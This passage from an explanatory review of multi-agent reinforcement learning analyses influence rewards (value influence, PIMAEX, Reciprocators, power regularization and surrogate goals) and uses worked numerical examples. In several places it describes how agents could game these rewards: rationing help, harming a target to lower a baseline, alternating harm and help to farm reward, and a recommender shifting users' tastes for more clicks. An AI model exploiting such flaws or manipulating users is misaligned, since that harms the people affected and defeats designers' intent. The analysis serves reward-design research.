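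Wang and colleagues tested the Value of Interaction on several tasks besides the maze with three closed rooms, using five random seeds for each. In one task, two agents had to get through a door that stayed open only while one of them stood on a switch, so one agent had to hold it open for the other, which then had to hold it open from the far side. Agents with the new reward learned to do this, but those with the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues plus a curiosity bonus did not succeed. In another task, two agents had to push a heavy box to a wall within 300 steps. The existing methods rarely earned any reward, while the agents of Wang and colleagues were much more successful.

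All these tasks were fully cooperative, so whatever helped the target towards the goal also helped the influencer. The results show that value influence can guide a team's exploration, but not that it would restrain an influencer that gains from harming its target.

In the example where an influencer either points to a hidden apple or blocks a fruit patch, value influence removes the reward for blocking, but it doesn't reward pointing either, because it compares the influencer with its own usual behaviour. An influencer that always points to the hidden apple leaves the target with 1 point wherever the apple is, so the average over the influencer's own policy is also 1 and its value influence is 0. An influencer that always occupies one of the two patches leaves the target with 0.5 whichever patch it chooses, so its value influence is also 0.

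### When rationed help pays best

A designer who wants to reward only beneficial influence might reward positive value influence and ignore negative value influence. If the baseline averages over the influencer's own policy, this gives the influencer an incentive to help only some of the time, because helping more often raises the baseline against which its help is measured.

Suppose an influencer can either help its target, which raises the target's return by D, or leave it alone. It helps with probability p, so the baseline is pD. Helping then earns D − pD = (1 − p)D. Leaving the target alone has a value influence of −pD, which the designer ignores. The average reward is

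p(1 − p)D,

which is highest when p is 1/2. An influencer that always helps earns nothing, because its help has become the baseline. If the baseline were instead what happens when the influencer does nothing, the average reward would be pD, and constant help would earn the most. The table applies both baselines to this invented case, with D set to 1 point.

| Share of steps with help | Own average as baseline, losses ignored | Own average as baseline, losses counted | "Do nothing" as baseline |
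|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An influencer that rations its help can earn more reward by also harming the target. If p = 1/2 and the influencer takes 1 point from the target whenever it doesn't help, the baseline falls to 0 and each act of help earns a reward of 1. The influencer's average reward doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, while the target's average gain drops from 0.5 points to 0.

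Counting losses still gives the influencer an incentive to help during training, even though its average reward is 0 whatever it does, as the third column of the table shows. A learning algorithm compares the rewards for different actions, and the baseline is the same for both. Helping earns (1 − p)D and not helping earns −pD, so helping is always better by D. As long as the algorithm holds the baseline fixed while it updates the policy, each update makes help more frequent. Recomputing the baseline returns the average to 0, but the gap between the two actions is still D. Wang and colleagues train their agents in roughly this way, recomputing the baseline only periodically and ignoring its dependence on the influencer's policy in between.

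Ignoring losses shrinks the gap to (1 − p)D, which still favours helping but gets smaller as the influencer helps more often. This matters when helping reduces the influencer's environmental reward. Suppose each act of help loses it 0.2 points, and all the weights are 1. With losses counted, the gap stays at 1 point, so the influencer learns to help every time. With losses ignored, the gap falls to 0.2 once the influencer helps on 80 per cent of steps, so it doesn't learn to help more often than that.

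Some training methods, such as the population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, compare whole policies instead of single actions. If losses are ignored, such a method would score p(1 − p) − 0.2p and favour influencers that help only 40 per cent of the time. If losses are counted, only the 0.2 points lost by helping would affect the score, so the method would favour influencers that never help. A "do nothing" baseline avoids both results because the influencer's own habits can't affect it.

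### Multiplying influence by the target's reward

*PIMAEX* proposes a reward that combines several kinds of influence. For each target, the influencer receives

w₁ I + w₂ I r + w₃ v,

where I measures how far the influencer's message changed the target's policy, r is the target's own reward, v is value influence, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts. The first term is essentially the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, and the last resembles the Value of Interaction. The middle term is new. It gives the influencer a share in the target's reward, in proportion to how much it influenced what the target did.

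The product depends on whether the target's reward is positive or negative, not on whether the influence raised that reward. Suppose an influencer changes its target's policy by 1 bit in each of these invented cases.

| Target's reward without → with the influence | Influence × reward | Change in the target's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 → 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −2 → −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the second case, the influencer earns 1 point for making the target worse off, when it would have earned nothing by leaving the target alone. In the third, it loses 1 point for reducing the target's loss. If every reward in the game were 3 points higher, the influencer would earn 2 points in the third case for helping the target by the same amount.

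The product still improves on counting influence alone, because between two equally influential options it favours the one that leaves the target with more. Pointing to the apple earns 1 bit × 1 point = 1, and blocking a patch earns 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. But blocking also gains the influencer fruit worth 0.5, so with equal weights the two options tie. Under value influence with a "do nothing" baseline, pointing would earn 0.5 and blocking would earn 0, because the fruit gained would cancel a value influence of −0.5.

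The paper also considers measuring influence by pointwise mutual information, which can be negative. A target that resists a message and does well would then reduce the influencer's reward. This weakens the incentive to harm but does not remove it. Suppose a target takes a 2-point action nine times in ten and a 1-point action otherwise, and a message reverses those odds. The influencer earns 2.2 on average with pointwise mutual information, compared with 2.8 with divergence. A message with the opposite effect would earn 5.4 with pointwise mutual information.

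*PIMAEX* tested each term separately in a game for four agents. Each agent can consume items from its own production line for 1 point, or explore, which earns nothing immediately but eventually raises production for everyone. Exploring is sure to succeed only if at least two agents do it at the same time. The part of each agent that chose messages learned only from the new reward, not directly from environmental reward.

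All three terms produced higher group returns than curiosity alone. The second produced the highest return, and the first, which ignores the target's reward, produced the most exploration. With the second term, two of the four agents did most of the exploring while the other two mainly consumed. The paper suggests that the agents specialised, but the consumers may also have been free-riding on the explorers, and we can't tell which from the group's return.

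The experiment could not reveal the flaw in the product because no action in this game directly takes anything from another agent and no environmental reward was negative. The target's reward also included a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so an influencer could gain by leading its target somewhere new even if the target earned no points there. Each result comes from three random seeds in one small game.

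### Repaying help and harm

Zhou and colleagues use value influence differently. Their agents, called Reciprocators, earn extra reward for treating a partner as the partner has treated them. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance, B, which rises when the partner helps it and falls when the partner harms it. The balance also moves the other way when the Reciprocator repays the help or harm:

new B = old B + v(partner on Reciprocator) − v(Reciprocator on partner).

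At each step the Reciprocator receives its environmental reward plus a weighted reciprocal reward:

reciprocal reward = old B × v(Reciprocator on partner).

If the partner has been helpful, B is positive and helping it earns reward. If the partner has been harmful, B and the effect of harming it are both negative, so their product is positive and the harm earns reward. In this invented sequence, the partner first lowers the Reciprocator's score by 2 points, and the Reciprocator then harms the partner by 1 point at a time.

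| Event | Old balance | Reciprocal reward | New balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner harms the Reciprocator by 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Reciprocator harms the partner by 1 | −2 | −2 × −1 = +2 | −1 |
| Reciprocator harms the partner by 1 | −1 | −1 × −1 = +1 | 0 |
| Reciprocator harms the partner by 1 | 0 | 0 × −1 = 0 | +1 |

The formula therefore rewards punishment by design, but limits it. Once the balance returns to zero, further harm earns nothing, and after that the Reciprocator earns reward for making amends. If the Reciprocator had forgiven its partner and helped by 1 point while the balance was −2, it would have lost 2 points of reciprocal reward.

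Zhou and colleagues ran a tournament in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gets about −1 per round if both cooperate and about −2 if both defect. LOLA and M-FOS are the opponent-shaping methods described earlier.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator and naive learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
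| Reciprocator and LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 |
| Reciprocator and M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |
| Reciprocator and Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 |

The Reciprocator led a naive learner to cooperate without exploiting it, and M-FOS gained only a small advantage over the Reciprocator. In the Coin Game, a Reciprocator taught a naive learner to collect mostly its own coins, and both earned positive rewards. When M-FOS played a naive learner, it collected coins so fast that the learner got far fewer. Two Reciprocators playing each other each earned about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 reported for a version of LOLA that has to estimate its opponent's policy.

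The baseline made cooperation unstable in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where agents learned from sampled games. The Reciprocator first taught the naive learner to cooperate. As that cooperation became predictable, the learner's value influence fell towards zero, because the baseline already included it. The Reciprocator then followed its environmental reward and began to defect. When the learner defected in return, its value influence reappeared and the Reciprocator went back to cooperating. According to Zhou and colleagues, this cycle repeats. Predictable cooperation goes unrewarded here for the same reason that constant help did in the rationing example.

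A partner could also manipulate the baseline by behaving badly for a while, so that ordinary behaviour afterwards looks like a favour. To make this harder, Zhou and colleagues estimate the baseline from several earlier episodes instead of only the latest one.

The formula has another possible weakness, which the experiments did not test. If the partner does nothing, the Reciprocator can harm it by 1 point, which earns no reward but raises the balance to +1, and then help it by 1 point, which earns 1 point of reward and returns the balance to 0. It could repeat this cycle indefinitely and earn reward each time, although the partner ends each cycle where it began. This works only if the baseline does not predict the alternation, since a baseline that predicted each move would reduce both effects to zero.

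Whether the punishment is coercion depends on the definition. Nozick's account seems to require an explicit demand, and a Reciprocator makes none. But it does influence its partner by imposing losses, because the partner learns which actions bring them and avoids those actions. Many people would accept this in the Coin Game, where the punishment deters the partner from taking coins that belong to someone else. The punishment resembles the fines that a group of targets could use to deter a gatekeeper.

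The formula doesn't account for what belongs to whom, so anything that lowers the Reciprocator's expected return below the baseline counts as harm. Suppose a grower has been giving a Reciprocator fruit on half of all days. On any day without fruit, the grower's value influence is negative and the Reciprocator earns reward for punishing the grower, even though the grower only kept its own food. To permit self-defence but forbid extortion, a designer would have to add rules about who is entitled to what.

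Disagreement about how much an action helps or harms could also start a feud. If two Reciprocators agree, their balances are equal and opposite, and a punishment can return both to zero. But if the injured agent estimates the harm at 2 points and the other estimates it at 1, the injured agent will punish for the full 2. The other will then consider itself wronged by 1 point and retaliate.

### Making the target harder to exploit

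A target may be able to protect itself even if nobody changes the influencer's reward. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a penalty for depending on others. They define one agent's power over another as the most it could reduce the other's expected return by changing a single action:

power = expected return as things stand − expected return after the other agent's worst action.

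Each agent then maximises its return from the task minus λ times the power that others hold over it. In one example, an agent can choose between a secure 2 points and 3 points that its opponent could reduce to 0. The risky option scores 3 − 3λ, so the agent chooses the secure one if λ is above 1/3.

The penalty falls on the agent exposed to the power, not the agent that holds it. A gatekeeper that always opens the gate could still take away the target's 1 point of food at any time, so its power over the target is 1. With λ at 0.25, the target would leave for any other feeding ground worth more than 0.75. Emerson based his account of power on this kind of dependence, and the penalty gives the target a reason to reduce that dependence before anyone exploits it.

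Reversing the formula to penalise the gatekeeper for its power over the target would be a mistake, because the gatekeeper could avoid the penalty by starving the target permanently. Power is measured relative to the gatekeeper's normal behaviour, so if it always keeps the gate shut, its worst action makes no difference and its power is 0. Li and Dennis point out a similar case, in which an agent has no power because all its actions are equally bad for the other agent.

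They tested two ways of training agents with the penalty. In one, a program works out which of the other agent's actions would harm the learner most at each step and subtracts the penalty. In the other, the program occasionally makes the other agent sabotage the learner, so the learner discovers which situations are risky. In the test environment, two agents cook soup in a small kitchen with a shared pot and a slower private pot for each. The fastest arrangement is for one agent to use the shared pot, but the other can ruin its soup by adding the wrong ingredient. In a second version, mixing ingredients causes an explosion and loses 100,000 points. The table gives averages at the end of training, with power summed over each episode's steps.

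| Version and training | Task reward | Power over first agent | Power over second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruined soup, no penalty | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| Ruined soup, calculated penalty | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |
| Ruined soup, occasional sabotage | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |
| Explosion, no penalty | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion, calculated penalty | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |
| Explosion, occasional sabotage | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |

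The calculated penalty reduced task reward by about 10 per cent in both versions and nearly eliminated the risk of an explosion. Occasional sabotage worked in the first version but not in the second, where λ was so small that sabotage happened only about once in 10,000 steps. The explosion figures varied widely between training runs, partly because either agent could end up using the shared pot.

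These agents shared a single reward, so neither had any reason to sabotage the other. Li and Dennis prove that stable policies also exist when agents' interests conflict, but they did not test this case experimentally. Their measure covers only one bad action at a time, so it can miss harm that takes several steps. It also counts every form of trust as a risk. An agent that worked alone whenever it could would be hard to extort, but it would miss much of the benefit of cooperation, which influence rewards were meant to encourage.

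When a target can't avoid threats, it may still be able to make them less harmful. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a person gives an agent to draw threats away from what the person really cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice demands that Bob leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to work and costs her no more to carry out, but if Bob's agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

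In the earlier example of demands backed by a fining beam, the target could care as much about the influencer firing at an empty square as about being hit. If the influencer fired at the square instead, it would still lose 1 point, but the target would no longer lose 50. The influencer would still earn 1 bit each time the target obeyed, and the target would still lose a point by obeying. Surrogate goals therefore protect the target only when a threat fails.

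The threatener also has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate. Even then, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless threat unless the agent gives in to real threats a little less often than to harmless ones. Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 written scenarios to test whether language models could react to both kinds of threat in the same way. Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than fine-tuning it or having it translate each surrogate threat into an ordinary one before responding. Translation also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. The study did not test whether real threateners would switch to the harmless kind.

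### Values, baselines and bystanders

To reward beneficial influence, a designer needs to know what benefits the target. Wang and colleagues give agents access to one another's rewards and value functions during training, and Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocators observe one another's rewards. The influence reward doesn't require access to other agents' rewards or value functions. If the designer instead relied on targets to report their own values, they could exaggerate their losses to get more help.

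The problem is harder with people, because a system has to infer their values from their behavior. In the earlier recommender example, shifting a user's tastes produces 15 clicks over 20 steps, compared with 10 for catering to the tastes the user already has. If clicks are used to measure the user's return, the shift has a value influence of +5 relative to catering, so the reward would encourage it. Safe shifts and path-specific objectives are meant to remove this incentive. Rewarding value influence also doesn't discourage lies that benefit the target.

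The same behaviour can count as beneficial or harmful depending on the baseline. A gatekeeper that opens the gate half the time has a value influence of −0.5 if the gate would otherwise stay open, but +0.5 if it would otherwise stay shut. A "do nothing" baseline is safer than the influencer's own average because the influencer can't lower it by withholding help. But it doesn't settle whether the gate would otherwise be open or shut, or resolve the earlier disputes over promises and property.

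Finally, value influence covers only the agents that the designer includes. If an influencer takes 2 points of food from a bystander and gives them to its target, its value influence on the target is +2, and its reward does not include the bystander's loss. Wang and colleagues extend their measure to larger groups by adding up the effects on each agent, so the loss would count if the designer included the bystander in the group.

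The influencer's incentives then depend on how the designer adds up the effects. If the reward counts gains and ignores losses, the influencer can carry one apple back and forth between two agents and earn a point on every trip, although neither agent ends up with more food. Counting losses in full removes the reward for these trips, but the influencer would still earn 1 point by taking 3 points from one agent to give 4 to another. As with joint empowerment, the designer has to decide how much one agent may lose for another's benefit.
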